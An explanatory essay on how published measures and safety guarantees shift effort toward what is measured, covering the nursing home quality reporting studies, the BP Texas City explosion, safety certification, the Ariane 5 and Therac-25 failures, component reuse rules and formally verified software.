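The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the main American public health insurance programs, started the Nursing Home Quality Initiative in 2002. CMS published about ten measures for each home, such as the share of residents who need help with daily activities. The initiative began in April in six states (Colorado, Florida, Maryland, Ohio, Rhode Island and Washington) and expanded nationwide in November.

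Inspectors already visited each home about once a year, checked roughly 190 aspects of its care and management, and issued a citation for each one below the minimum standard. But consumers found citations hard to compare, so CMS chose a few aspects and turned them into simple figures. The published measures mostly concerned medical and nursing care, and left out much of what inspectors classed as quality of life and administration.

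Lu (2012), in *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality*, found that after the initiative began, nursing homes' scores improved on the reported dimensions and worsened on the unreported ones. Demand also became sensitive to the published scores, so homes had a reason to raise them. She found no evidence that homes had cut staff or other inputs, which suggests that they moved effort from unreported kinds of care to reported ones.

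A companion paper, Lu, in *How Do Nonprofits Respond to Quality Disclosure?*, shows how the comparison works. It covers 5,434 homes that inspectors visited between January and September 2002. Inspectors reached some homes before April and others after it, so Lu could compare the change in the six pilot states with the change elsewhere over the same months. The pilot states differed from the others as follows:

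| Outcome | Change in the pilot states relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Residents with bladder and bowel problems (reported) | Down about 1 percentage point, or 22% of the average |
| Residents confined to bed (reported) | Down |
| Daily activities, moving from bed to chair, depression (reported) | No clear change |
| Citations for quality of care that the measures left out | No clear change |
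| Citations for quality of life and administration (unreported) | Up |
| All citations | Up by about 1.2 per inspection |

Nonprofit homes responded in the same way as commercial ones, so the desire for profit can't be the whole explanation.

The design is good, but only six states started early, and citations depend on the inspectors as well as the homes. If inspectors in a few of those states became stricter in spring 2002, the homes would seem to have got worse. But if the inspectors had become stricter about everything, citations for medical and nursing care should have risen too, and those barely changed. The study also covers only the first few months of reporting, when homes may have been neglecting other work to improve their scores quickly.

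More citations don't necessarily mean that residents were worse off. Lu points out that nobody knows how much each dimension contributes to residents' health. If the reported dimensions matter most, moving effort to them could be a sensible use of limited staff.

### Where the nursing-home studies disagree

Other researchers found that clinical care left out of the published measures improved on average. The gains were largest in homes that scored well or had greatly improved their scores. In low-scoring homes, this care stayed the same or got worse. Another analysis found that the initiative generally had little effect on quality, although homes with more competitors improved more.

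Werner, Konetzka and colleagues (2009), in *Impact of Public Reporting on Quality of Postacute Care*, studied patients recovering in nursing homes after a hospital stay. They used small homes, whose figures CMS did not publish, as a comparison group. Two of the three reported measures improved. The rate of potentially preventable returns to hospital, which was not a reported measure, did not clearly improve.

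These findings can be reconciled, partly because the studies measured different things. Lu counted citations, and those that rose were mostly for quality of life and administration. The studies of clinical care looked at work that nurses do alongside the reported tasks. An average can also hide opposite changes in good and bad homes. The evidence fits a modest shift of effort, largest where homes had little spare capacity and where the unreported work had little in common with the reported work.

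Homes can also raise a score without putting more effort into the care it measures. CMS counted recovering patients in the published figures only if they stayed for a minimum time. Suppose a home admits 100 such patients and 20 are in pain. If it sends five of the 20 back to hospital before the minimum stay, the published share in pain falls from 20% to about 16% (15 out of 95), even though the home has treated nobody's pain. *Shipping out instead of shaping up* (2013) identifies this kind of return to hospital as an unintended effect of public reporting. Homes assess their own residents for these measures, so part of an improvement may come from changes in how staff fill in the forms.

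Paying for quality does not reliably solve the problem. Between 2001 and 2009, eight states began paying nursing homes for quality through Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. Fewer residents were physically restrained, were in serious pain or had pressure sores. Other measures that the states paid for stayed the same or got worse, and the number of citations rose slightly even though some payments depended on it.

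The clearest evidence that rewards shift effort toward what is measured comes from outside health care. *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, by Hong, Hossain and colleagues, reports a field experiment with 126 workers in Chinese factories, in which a bonus for each item produced led workers to make more items at the expense of quality. Because the researchers introduced the bonus themselves, they could be more confident about its effect than anyone studying nursing homes. But bad stitching or soldering is very different from neglecting a frail resident, whom staff know and may care about.

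### The explosion at Texas City

An oil refinery has to prevent harms that differ greatly in size and frequency. Personal safety means preventing accidents such as slips, falls and people being hit by vehicles, which happen many times a year at a large site. Process safety means keeping flammable and toxic material inside the equipment, which depends on things like accurate gauges, sound pipes and careful start-up procedures. Serious process safety failures are rare.

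On March 23, 2005, workers were restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* describes how a distillation tower flooded with hydrocarbons and its pressure rose too high. The liquid overfilled a blowdown drum, a vessel that vented directly into the air, and shot out of its stack. The explosions that followed killed 15 people and injured 180. All 15 died in or near work trailers, the closest of them 121 feet from the drum.

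Carolyn Merritt chaired the Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents. She said BP had judged its safety record by the number of injuries to individuals, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. At the Board's urging, BP had set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to review its five American refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) found that BP had emphasised personal safety and greatly improved it, but had not emphasised process safety. The panel concluded that BP "mistakenly interpreted improving personal injury rates" as a sign that process safety was acceptable, as Izundu reported in the Oil & Gas Journal.

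The panel described two responses that are easy to confuse. BP put its effort into preventing the accidents it counted, as the multitask model predicts. Its managers also mistook the count for evidence about the risk of explosions. An engineer could have corrected that mistake in one conversation, but a manager whose bonus or reputation depended on the injury rate might still have put off replacing a pipe.

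Injury rates can't reveal a growing risk of explosion because explosions are rare. Suppose poor maintenance raises the yearly chance of a major explosion from 1 in 50 to 1 in 10. The badly maintained refinery still has a 59% chance of going five years without an explosion, compared with 90% for a well-maintained one. Five years without an explosion are therefore only slight evidence of good maintenance, and the injury rate could fall in each of those years even if maintenance is poor.

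The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces American workplace safety rules, relied on the same statistic and concentrated its inspections on plants with high injury rates. The Board's investigators said that this had reduced OSHA's attention to process safety, according to EHS Today's *CSB* (2007). OSHA carried out only one planned process-safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998, although the refinery had fatal accidents between 1985 and 2005. A plant that reduced its minor injuries could therefore receive less scrutiny of its major hazards.

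### Why the accident does not show that measurement caused the neglect

The Board interviewed 370 witnesses and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, so its account of what went wrong at Texas City is well supported. But one accident isn't enough to show whether the injury statistics caused BP to neglect process safety.

There are other explanations for the neglect. BP acquired the refinery in its 1999 merger with Amoco, and the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that cost-cutting, production pressure and a failure to invest had harmed safety. A company that wants to save money may skimp on maintenance whatever statistics it keeps, because maintenance is expensive and the danger from delaying it is invisible for years. Falling injury rates might then have helped prolong the neglect by reassuring managers about a decision they had already made for other reasons.

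There is also no comparison group. Refineries that tracked injuries and had no explosion aren't investigated in the same detail, and a refinery that ignored injury rates might have neglected its pipes as well. The Baker panel found similar weaknesses at BP's other American refineries, which suggests a company-wide cause. But the refineries shared an owner, a budget and a way of measuring safety, and the panel's findings can't separate the effects of these. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board also noted that the panel was not asked to find the root causes of the explosion.

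A better test would follow many refineries over time and record small leaks, fires and overdue equipment inspections as well as injuries. If leaks tended to rise after a company began to reward low injury rates, but not at comparable refineries without that change, that would be good evidence that effort had moved to what was measured. Texas City is strong evidence that managers can mistake one kind of safety for another, but it is only a plausible illustration of the multitask model.

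### Workplaces with a certified safety system

Companies can also pay an outside auditor to certify how they manage safety. One international standard for this, OHSAS 18001 (since replaced by ISO 45001), required a workplace to have certain processes and procedures but not a low injury rate. A buyer who treats the certificate as proof of safe operations is therefore assuming that good procedures produce good results.

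Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, tested this assumption by combining certifiers' records with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. The main difficulty was that careful employers were more likely to seek a certificate. Workplaces that went on to get certified already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones that did not, so comparing the two groups after certification would have made that difference look like an effect of the certificate.

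To control for it, the researchers also compared the change in cases after certification with the change at similar uncertified workplaces. BSI, a British company that sells certification, summarises the result as a 20% reduction in cases, based on roughly 300 certified workplaces, with similar reductions for cases of different severity. BSI goes too far in calling the finding conclusive, because an employer might seek certification at the same time as it hires a better safety manager, while a similar uncertified workplace might do neither. The similar fall in severe cases is reassuring, though, because employers can more easily leave a minor cut off the record than a broken leg.

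Other studies are mostly smaller or measure different things. Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014), in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, studied 211 certified American manufacturers and found that safety, sales growth, productivity and profitability all improved after certification. The gains were larger in firms with complex operations where a fault in one step spreads quickly to the next, as it does in a refinery. A study of six Iranian companies, three of them certified, found no clear reduction in injuries, and only one of the certified companies improved. Six companies are too few to rule out a 20% effect.

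None of these results supports the worry that certified employers relax and let ordinary injuries rise. But they are weak evidence about rare disasters, because recorded injuries are largely the kind of statistic that misled BP. Suppose that at some plant, on average, everyday accidents kill one worker every five years (0.2 a year) and explosions kill 15 every 30 years (0.5 a year). If certification cuts the everyday deaths by 20%, it prevents 0.04 deaths a year. An 8% rise in the risk of explosion, which no study of 300 workplaces could detect, would cancel that gain.

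### When measured and unmeasured care improve together

In the multitask model, work on one task can also help with another, and Lu suggests that this happened in nursing homes. Some unreported parts of care overlap with the reported ones, while others compete with them for nurses' time. For example, an aide who helps a resident to the toilet on a regular schedule improves a published figure and may also notice a sore on the resident's back, but she has less time for activities such as an afternoon of music. This would explain why citations for unreported nursing care held steady while those for quality of life rose.

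At a refinery, the overlap between personal and process safety is probably smaller. Requiring gloves and handrails does little to stop a corroded pipe from failing, and different people handle the two kinds of safety. Some habits, such as reporting faults promptly, could help with both, so the effect of an injury target would depend on how managers try to meet it. If they encourage workers to report every hazard, they will also hear about leaks, but if they punish teams for reported injuries, workers may learn to keep quiet about injuries and leaks alike.

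Unreported care improved most in homes that were already doing well or improving fast. These homes may have had enough staff and good enough managers to respond to a new measure without taking time from something else. A weak home under pressure to raise its scores has fewer options, so publishing scores may widen the gap between good and bad homes even when average care improves.

Another approach is to measure more of what matters. The five-star ratings that CMS introduced for nursing homes in 2008 rely heavily on inspectors' citations (Lu 2023, *Residents at Risk*), so they cover many aspects of care that the first published measures left out. After Texas City, the Chemical Safety Board called for new indicators of safety. By counting small leaks, for instance, managers would learn much sooner than by counting explosions whether process safety was slipping, because leaks happen far more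 often.

Broader measures still leave gaps. *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality* found that nursing homes improve several core aspects of care for an inspection, and that nearly all of the improvement disappears once the inspection ends. Here effort moves between weeks instead of between tasks. Inspection ratings still predicted which homes were better, so they can help a family choose between homes, but they overstate the care a resident will get in an ordinary week.

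## Ariane 5, Therac-25 and the reuse of trusted components

A component's good record in one system can't show that it will be safe in another. Engineers reuse components because using a part with years of service is cheaper than developing a new one, and often safer. But the record covers only the conditions the part has operated under, and engineers who drop a test or a backup because of that record are relying on those conditions still holding.

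Reused software contributed to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket in 1996 and to the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiation machine between 1985 and 1987. Nobody had formally verified either system. People trusted them because of past service and qualification (the tests and reviews meant to show that a component meets its requirements).

### Ariane 5

On June 4, 1996, Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket veered off course on its first flight and exploded, about 40 seconds after its launch sequence began. The inquiry board chaired by Lions traced the fault to the inertial reference system (*Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure*, 1996). This unit measures the rocket's orientation and motion and sends the data to the main computer, which steers by swivelling the engine nozzles. Ariane 5 carried an active unit and a standby with identical hardware and software. Their design was practically the same as on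 the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

The part of the software that failed aligned the unit before launch and had no purpose in flight. On Ariane 4 it kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that, if controllers halted the countdown in the last few seconds, they could restart it without repeating the alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. Launch crews used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that both rockets would have the same software. The board presumed that they thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4.

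The failure happened in these steps:

1. Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times faster than Ariane 4. A value in the alignment software called the horizontal bias, which depends on that speed, grew much larger than the engineers expected.
2. The software tried to convert this value to a 16-bit integer, a format that can't hold a number above 32,767. The value was too large, and the conversion caused an error.
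3. The code had no protection against an error in this conversion. The specification required the unit to report any such error and shut down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason.
4. The active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
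5. The rocket turned so sharply that the force of the air tore off its boosters, which triggered the self-destruct system.

The alignment software would have stopped by itself about ten seconds later.

#### Why the conversion had no protection

The engineers had left out the protection on purpose. They wanted to use no more than 80% of the unit's computing capacity, and each extra check used some of it. They found seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left three unprotected, including the horizontal bias, because they reasoned that these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

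On Ariane 4, the rocket's trajectory kept the horizontal bias below the limit. But the Lions inquiry found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The code also did not record why they were left unprotected, so outside reviewers could hardly have noticed the assumption that their values would stay within range. More successful Ariane 4 flights would not have revealed the problem, because the horizontal bias would have stayed below the limit on all of them.

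The Ariane 5 project partners agreed to leave the new trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification. The board gives no reason for this. Engineers rigorously tested the unit under environmental conditions beyond those expected on Ariane 5, but never tested it with the new rocket's countdown and trajectory.

#### The test that engineers dropped

The engineers could also have found the fault in simulations of the whole flight. They first planned to connect the real units and feed them artificial signals, but in 1992 they switched to software models of the units. One of their four reasons was that the units "should be considered to be fully qualified at equipment level". The other three were technical. For example, the artificial signals could not match the precision of the real sensors.

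The board accepted all four reasons as technically valid. But it saw a definite risk in assuming that the units were validated for the new rocket because they had been qualified on their own or used on Ariane 4. After the accident, simulations using the lost flight's trajectory reproduced the failure.

This is a dropped safeguard as the first section uses the term, and the component's approval was one of the stated reasons for dropping it. The evidence that the safeguard would have been kept without that approval is weaker, since the technical reasons alone might have been enough.

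The standby unit did not help because it ran the same software. The Ariane programme had designed its backups for random hardware faults, which rarely affect two units at once, and treated software as correct until shown to be faulty. The Lions report recommends assuming that software is faulty until it is shown to be correct. The frozen sensors at Perpignan also defeated a design that assumed two identical parts would not fail together.

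In its statement *Ariane 501* (1996), the European Space Agency promised to switch off the alignment function after lift-off, stop faults from shutting down the unit's processor, and test the unit's electronics with real trajectories.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). It treated shallow tumors with electrons and deeper ones with X-rays. To produce X-rays, it fired an electron beam at a target, using a beam about 100 times as strong as the one for electron treatment. A turntable moved the equipment for each treatment into the beam's path. The equipment for electrons included magnets that spread the beam, and the equipment for X-rays was the target and a filter that absorbed much of the energy. If the strong beam came on without the target and filter in place, it could give the patient a massive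 overdose.

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25 overdosed six people, three of whom died from the overdose or its complications. Leveson and Turner (1993) reconstructed the accidents from lawsuits and government records in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*. Leveson notes in *Medical Devices* that nobody officially investigated the accidents, so there is only partial information about how AECL developed the software.

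#### From hardware interlocks to software

AECL and a French partner had built two earlier machines, the Therac-6 and Therac-20, by adding a computer to accelerators that could work without one. Both machines kept the usual hardware interlocks, which prevent the beam from turning on in a dangerous configuration.

One programmer developed the Therac-25's software, starting from the Therac-6 code and borrowing routines from the Therac-20. AECL designed the new machine around the computer and decided not to duplicate all the hardware protection of the older machines, so software that had mostly added convenience now had to prevent overdoses.

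On March 21, 1986, a Therac-25 operator at a cancer center in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons, and quickly corrected it. The machine needed about eight seconds to set its magnets, and the software could miss a correction made in that time. The turntable moved to the electron position while the beam stayed at X-ray strength, and the software didn't check that the two matched.

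The Therac-25 stopped, displayed "Malfunction 54" and showed a dose far below the prescription. The operator was used to harmless stoppages, so she pressed the key to continue. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads (a unit of absorbed radiation), but later simulations put the actual dose at 16,500 to 25,000. He died five months after the treatment. Within three weeks of treating him, the same operator made and corrected the same typing mistake for another patient, who also died.

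#### The same fault on the older machine

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy center in Chicago, looked for the fault in his Therac-20. Fuses blew and breakers tripped whenever a new class of students began to use it. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing the treatment data triggered the same software error. On the Therac-20, independent circuits kept the beam from turning on, so the error was only a nuisance.

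This is strong evidence that the interlocks had been preventing accidents, because the same error occurred on machines with and without them. The software's history was misleading because it had run together with the interlocks on the older machines. If the software calls for a dangerous beam once in 10,000 treatments, and the interlocks fail to stop one such beam in 1,000, accidents occur once in 10 million treatments. A million treatments then have a 90% chance of passing without an accident. Without the interlocks, the same software would cause about 100 accidents per million treatments on average.

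AECL cited past use as a reason for confidence. In its safety analysis of March 1983, it assumed that tests on a simulator and on machines in the field had reduced programming errors, and it left any remaining errors out of the calculation. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without justifying the figure.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the US, also relied on earlier products. Before AECL sold the Therac-25, the FDA required only a notification showing that the machine was substantially equivalent in safety and effectiveness to one already on the market. This comparison is reliable only if it correctly identifies what made the older device safe.

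#### What the clinics believed

After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL suspected a fault in a switch that sensed the turntable's position. It could not reproduce the failure, but it changed the mechanism and claimed that safety had improved by "at least five orders of magnitude", a factor of 100,000. That December, a patient at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn. A physicist there later explained that, because of the claimed improvement, the staff "did not believe that there could have been any accelerator malfunction".

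The claim was about the hazard that AECL had identified, but the staff took it as a reason to rule out any malfunction. They misread what the guarantee covered, in the sense described in the first section. But AECL had also told them that the machine could not have caused the injury and that there had apparently been no similar cases, so they might have stopped looking for a malfunction even without the figure.

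The evidence from Tyler is also mixed. The operator testified that her instructors had mentioned so many safety mechanisms that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible. She had also become insensitive to error messages because the machine stopped so often. At another clinic, a therapist reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. An operator so used to errors might have pressed the key even if she had trusted the machine less.

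The January 1987 overdose, again in Yakima, came from a different software error. An AECL manager said changes planned after the Tyler accidents, but not yet installed, would have prevented it. The final changes included a hardware circuit that could shut off the beam independently of the software. An FDA official, Ed Miller, wrote that he could not be certain all the software problems had been found, but was confident that the added safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences.

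### Unexamined assumptions and deliberate trades

In the Ariane 5 and Therac-25 cases, engineers carried assumptions into new systems without noticing. They also knowingly gave up protection to save money, time or computing capacity.

| Decision | What engineers gained | Did they know they were giving up protection? |
|---|---|---|
| Ariane: leave three variables unprotected | Computing capacity | Yes, but they thought the risk was negligible |
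| Ariane: keep the alignment software running in flight | No change to software that worked | Apparently not |
| Ariane: leave the new trajectory out of the specification | Unclear | Apparently not |
| Ariane: replace the real units with models in simulations | A more precise and simpler simulation | Yes, they gave up a test of the real units |
| Therac-25: leave out hardware interlocks | Probably lower cost | Yes, but they may have thought the software made up for it |

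The Ariane accident would not have happened without both kinds of decision. Leaving the horizontal bias unprotected was a trade-off that did no harm on Ariane 4. It became dangerous when the partners moved the software to a faster rocket without examining the reasoning behind the trade-off.

AECL's motive is harder to establish. Leveson and Turner suggest that companies in general leave out hardware interlocks either because they think the interlocks are not worth the expense or because they trust software more than hardware. These reasons can reinforce each other, since a manager who trusts the software will see less point in paying for an interlock. Without AECL's internal records, nobody can say how much each reason contributed.

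A written list of assumptions could have alerted the Ariane partners to a limit they had overlooked, but it would do less to stop a company that knows an interlock is missing and prefers to save the money. Stopping such a company takes an outside reviewer who can refuse approval or a customer who insists on the interlock. Several clinics added their own hardware protection to their Therac-25s, though AECL called one such interlock, in Vancouver, redundant.

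### Rules for reusing approved components

Leveson and Turner write that "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". Standards for reuse try to apply this by requiring the new user to check the conditions under which the component is safe.

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, describes a "safety element out of context", a part that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The supplier assumes certain safety requirements and conditions of use, designs the part around them, and passes these assumptions on with the part. The carmaker must then check that the assumptions hold in its design. For example, a chip supplier might assume that a separate circuit will cut the power if the chip stops responding. A carmaker that leaves out the circuit can't rely on the supplier's safety case, and has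 to restore the protection or show that the car is safe without it.

*Reusable Software Components* (2004), a circular from the Federal Aviation Administration, sets out a voluntary procedure for reusing software components such as operating systems and libraries. For each objective in the aviation software standard, the developer states whether it claims full, partial or no credit, what it assumes about the component's use, and what work remains. A new user who does not meet the assumptions gets no credit for that objective. The developer must also describe any behavior that could harm the user's system, and the user may have to repeat tests on its own hardware.

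These rules address much of what went wrong with Ariane. The guidance unit's specification did not state the operating limits that resulted from its design, and Lions wanted to require such a statement for every mission-critical device. But a list can only include assumptions that somebody recognises, and the developers would have had to realise that the horizontal bias depended on the trajectory.

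The FAA procedure also lets a project for a new aircraft reuse a component without another FAA review of its data, provided that the component is unchanged and within its stated limits and nobody has identified a safety or performance concern. That is reasonable when the limits are complete. If they leave something out, the new project's engineers have to find the omission themselves, and the component's earlier acceptance may make them less inclined to look.

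A rule requiring the check does not show how often or how well engineers do it. Accident reports are a poor guide because they leave out reuse that worked. An auditor could sample reused components and count how many of the listed assumptions each new project tested. The quality of the check also matters, since Ariane's reviewers dealt with thousands of problems and still missed the fatal one. Lions therefore recommended that reviewers examine the substance of arguments instead of only confirming that somebody had done the verification.

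Spacecraft designs can still exceed the limits their hardware was qualified for. Boeing's Starliner capsule carried two astronauts to the International Space Station in 2024 but returned without them, and they came home on a SpaceX craft in March 2025. According to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap*, investigators found that Boeing's propulsion design had "allowed hardware to operate outside qualification limits". NASA also lists "qualification gaps" among the causes. The case is evidence about using hardware beyond its tested range, whether or not that hardware had flown on another spacecraft.

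The investigators also found that NASA's wish to keep two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced its assessment of the risk. This resembles trading safety for another goal, although the people involved may not have seen it that way. NASA had taken a hands-off approach to managing Boeing, so it did not know the capsule well enough to certify it with confidence. Without that knowledge, a list of qualification limits would have been of little use, because NASA could not have told whether the capsule was exceeding them.

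## Formally verified software and the checks it replaces

Engineers trusted the software in Ariane 5 and the Therac-25 because it had worked before. A mathematical proof is a better reason to trust software, and so to drop a test or a review. Critics of formal verification warned decades ago that engineers would drop too many of these checks.

### A warning from 1979 and a reply

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, argued that program verification was "bound to fail". In their view, mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read the proof, put it in their own words and use the result elsewhere. Nobody does this with the long, tedious proofs about programs, so a programmer can only believe such a proof blindly or not at all.

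De Millo and colleagues imagined an automatic verifier. A programmer gives it a 300-line program and returns several hours later to a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They expected people to respond by weakening the rest of the system. Engineers add redundancy because they don't fully understand what they are building, and they tend to remove it once they feel the structure is provably right. When such a system does fail, the failure is massive, which they called the "Titanic effect".

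They predicted what the first section called a dropped safeguard. They said nobody had yet verified a working system, so they had no cases to cite.

In 2026 a post on Ivan Gavran's blog answered the paper point by point. According to a machine-written summary, Aktagon Signals' *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later*, the paper's warning assumes the worst about engineers and their tools and "doesn't hold". The summary also says that reliability needs peer review and layered defenses, which a proof does not replace. Both sides therefore think engineers should keep these defenses but disagree about whether they will, and the summary cites no evidence on that point.

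### When dropping a test is a good trade

Suppose that engineers prove a program free of one class of faults and then stop running some of its tests. The program no longer has faults of that class that the tests would have missed, but it may keep other faults that the tests would have caught. It ends up with fewer faults overall only if the first group is larger than the second.

For example, take a program with 100 faults, 60 of which a proof would rule out. The tests catch 70% of those 60, so they miss 18. Whether the proof can safely replace the tests depends on how many of the other 40 the tests catch:

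| Share of uncovered faults that the tests catch | Faults left with tests only | Faults left with proof only | Faults left with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 40 | 32 |
| 50% | 38 | 40 | 20 |

Replacing the tests with a proof improves the program in the first row but makes it slightly worse in the second. Keeping both the proof and the tests is always safest, but tests cost money that engineers could spend on other checks.

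#### Line 14 of the Paris Métro

Line 14 opened in 1998 with driverless trains. The manufacturer, Matra Transport, wrote the safety-critical software with the B method, in which engineers start from an abstract specification and add detail in steps until they reach code. At each step they prove that the more detailed version still satisfies the one before. The software had about 86,000 lines of Ada code, backed by almost 28,000 proofs.

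Matra then left out unit tests, which check each module of a program separately, but kept the tests of the whole system. Its engineers reported in 1999 that they had found no faults in the proven software during those tests or in the first months of service.

Matra's proof covered most of what the unit tests it replaced would have checked. A unit test checks whether a module does what its specification requires for a few chosen inputs, and the proof had established this for all inputs. The remaining tests could still reveal a wrong specification or a mismatch between the software and the trains. Unit tests also exercise the compiler, which turns source code into machine code, but a proof about source code doesn't. Matra instead used a processor that attaches check codes to data so that it can detect many hardware and compiler errors.

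Matra left out the tests because of the proof, which makes this the clearest case so far of a guarantee causing people to drop a safeguard. It does not show the harm that the 1979 paper predicted, but a manufacturer's report on its own product after a few months of service can't rule out rare faults.

#### The rules in aviation

Aviation has written rules for this trade. DO-333, which the standards body RTCA published in 2011, supplements the main standard for aircraft software. It lets a developer use a proof instead of some reviews and tests on these conditions:

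- The method must be sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false.
- The developer must state and justify every assumption.
- If the proof is about source code, the developer must show that the property still holds for the compiled program.
- Some tests on the aircraft's actual computer remain compulsory.

Besides looking for wrong results, developers normally measure which parts of the code their tests execute. A part that no test reaches may be dead code or a sign of a missing requirement. A proof does not produce this measurement, so a developer who replaces tests with a proof must also show by other means that the requirements are complete and that the code contains nothing unintended.

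DO-333 therefore requires developers to replace the side benefits of a test as well as its main purpose. The engineers who dropped the full simulation of Ariane 5's guidance units had no such rule requiring them to consider what else the simulation would have revealed.

### Faults at the edge of the proof

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca and colleagues read and tested the code of three research systems, IronFleet, Chapar and Verdi, which keep data consistent across several computers. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proven part to the network and operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. Some bugs crashed servers or gave clients wrong results.

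The researchers found no bugs in the proven protocols, so the proofs worked as intended. They also built a tool for testing the boundary between verified and unverified code, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically. Ordinary testing could therefore have caught most of the bugs. This does not show that the proofs had made the developers careless, because research prototypes often get little testing whether or not anyone verifies them.

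#### The dispute over Cryspen's libraries

Cryspen makes cryptographic libraries and has formally verified parts of them. In February 2026 Symbolic Software, a company that sells security services, published five vulnerabilities in Cryspen's code. A week later Cryspen replied that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". It attributed one fault to fallback code for a processor-specific instruction and another to "an unverified wrapper" around verified code.

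Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* complains that the reply left out the most serious faults. In one, a counter could return to zero and make the library reuse a number that must never repeat, which can let an attacker read or forge messages. The company then searched the verified code and reported three more faults concerning ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging secret keys that is meant to resist quantum computers.

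| Fault | Was the running code wrong? | Why the proof did not expose it |
|---|---|---|
| The specification for decompression adds the wrong constant | No | The build accepted the proof linking code and specification without checking it |
| The specification for encryption leaves out a mathematical step | No | The same |
| A lemma states that 12-bit numbers fit in one bit | Symbolic Software reports no error in the code | The build skipped slow proofs by default |

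The first fault is a wrong rounding constant in the specification of ML-KEM's decompression. To divide by a number and round to the nearest integer, a programmer first adds half of that number. Compression divides by 3,329, so the specification correctly adds 1,664. Decompression divides by a power of two, but the specification adds 1,664 there too. With the one-bit setting, decompressing 0 therefore gives 832 instead of 0.

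This specification is plainly wrong, and a test with a handful of inputs would have revealed the error. Symbolic Software says it is wrong for every input at each of the five settings the company checked, but that is slightly overstated. At the 11-bit setting, the wrong and right formulas agree on about 69% of inputs, including 0.

Cryspen's statement is true in a narrow sense, since none of these three faults made the verified code compute a wrong result. But Cryspen's documentation listed both the module with the false lemma and the code that calls the faulty specifications as fully verified, although the build did not check that module's proof. In the first section, a specification could be wrong even though the proof was right, whereas here no one had finished checking the proof against the specification.

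The dropped check was thus the verification itself. The setting that skipped slow proofs presumably saved time, and Symbolic Software found no automatic process that ever ran them. Nothing in the dispute suggests that Cryspen cut back its testing because it trusted its proofs. Symbolic Software is also in a bitter quarrel with Cryspen, which it says blocked its account and then adopted its fixes. Anyone can check its claims about the code in the public files, but its account of Cryspen's motives deserves more caution.

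#### Searching for what a specification leaves out

Ji's *Finding False Assurance in Formal Verification of Software Systems* describes a way to search for gaps in specifications automatically. A tool makes small changes to a verified program and checks whether each altered version still satisfies the specification. If it does, the specification does not constrain the behavior that changed. The tool then uses the project's tests to judge whether the developers left the gap on purpose.

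The method helped confirm 13 such blind spots in one open-source project that used formal verification and 21 in another. The method depends on a good set of tests, so a team that dropped its tests after finishing the proof would also lose a way to check the specification.

### What developers say they do

The best evidence on whether verification changes testing comes from interviews with 14 experienced users of Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that tries to prove automatically that code meets its specification. In these interviews, reported in *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), everyone who had built substantial verified software also tested it.

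The developers mostly tested for problems that the proofs could not reveal. For example, a separate tool translates Dafny programs into a language such as Java or Go before they run, and the translation is not verified. One developer proved a small routine correct, but a test of it failed because the translation was wrong. Another team, after extensive testing with generated inputs, ran its verified program alongside the old one on real data for months and found seven or eight differences in their answers.

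Verification changed code review more. Developers generally did not read proofs, because a computer had already checked them. One said, "there is no need to look over somebody else's proof". Developers concentrated instead on the specifications, whose correctness the verifier can't check. This is a sensible use of the time a proof saves, and it fits the hopeful row of the multitask model, in which effort moves to the uncovered task.

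Some developers trusted more than they had proven:

- The developer who saw no need to read proofs reviewed only the assumptions that the verifier takes for granted, such as how an outside library behaves.
- Another did not check the data arriving from an unverified component, because the team controlled that component too.
- On one project, somebody changed the code of a library but not the description of it that the proof relied on.

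Skipping all verified code during review is risky because a specification can be too weak. One interviewee described a discount function whose specification required only that the result not be negative. A function that always returned zero would pass the proof, and a reviewer who read only the unverified assumptions would miss the error.

Some developers also valued verification because it let them optimize code aggressively without fear of breaking it. This is close to risk compensation in the strict sense, since they made riskier changes to get faster programs. These changes do little harm when the verifier checks every new version against the same specification. The risk could matter more in cryptography, because a proof that the results are correct does not cover leaks through timing.

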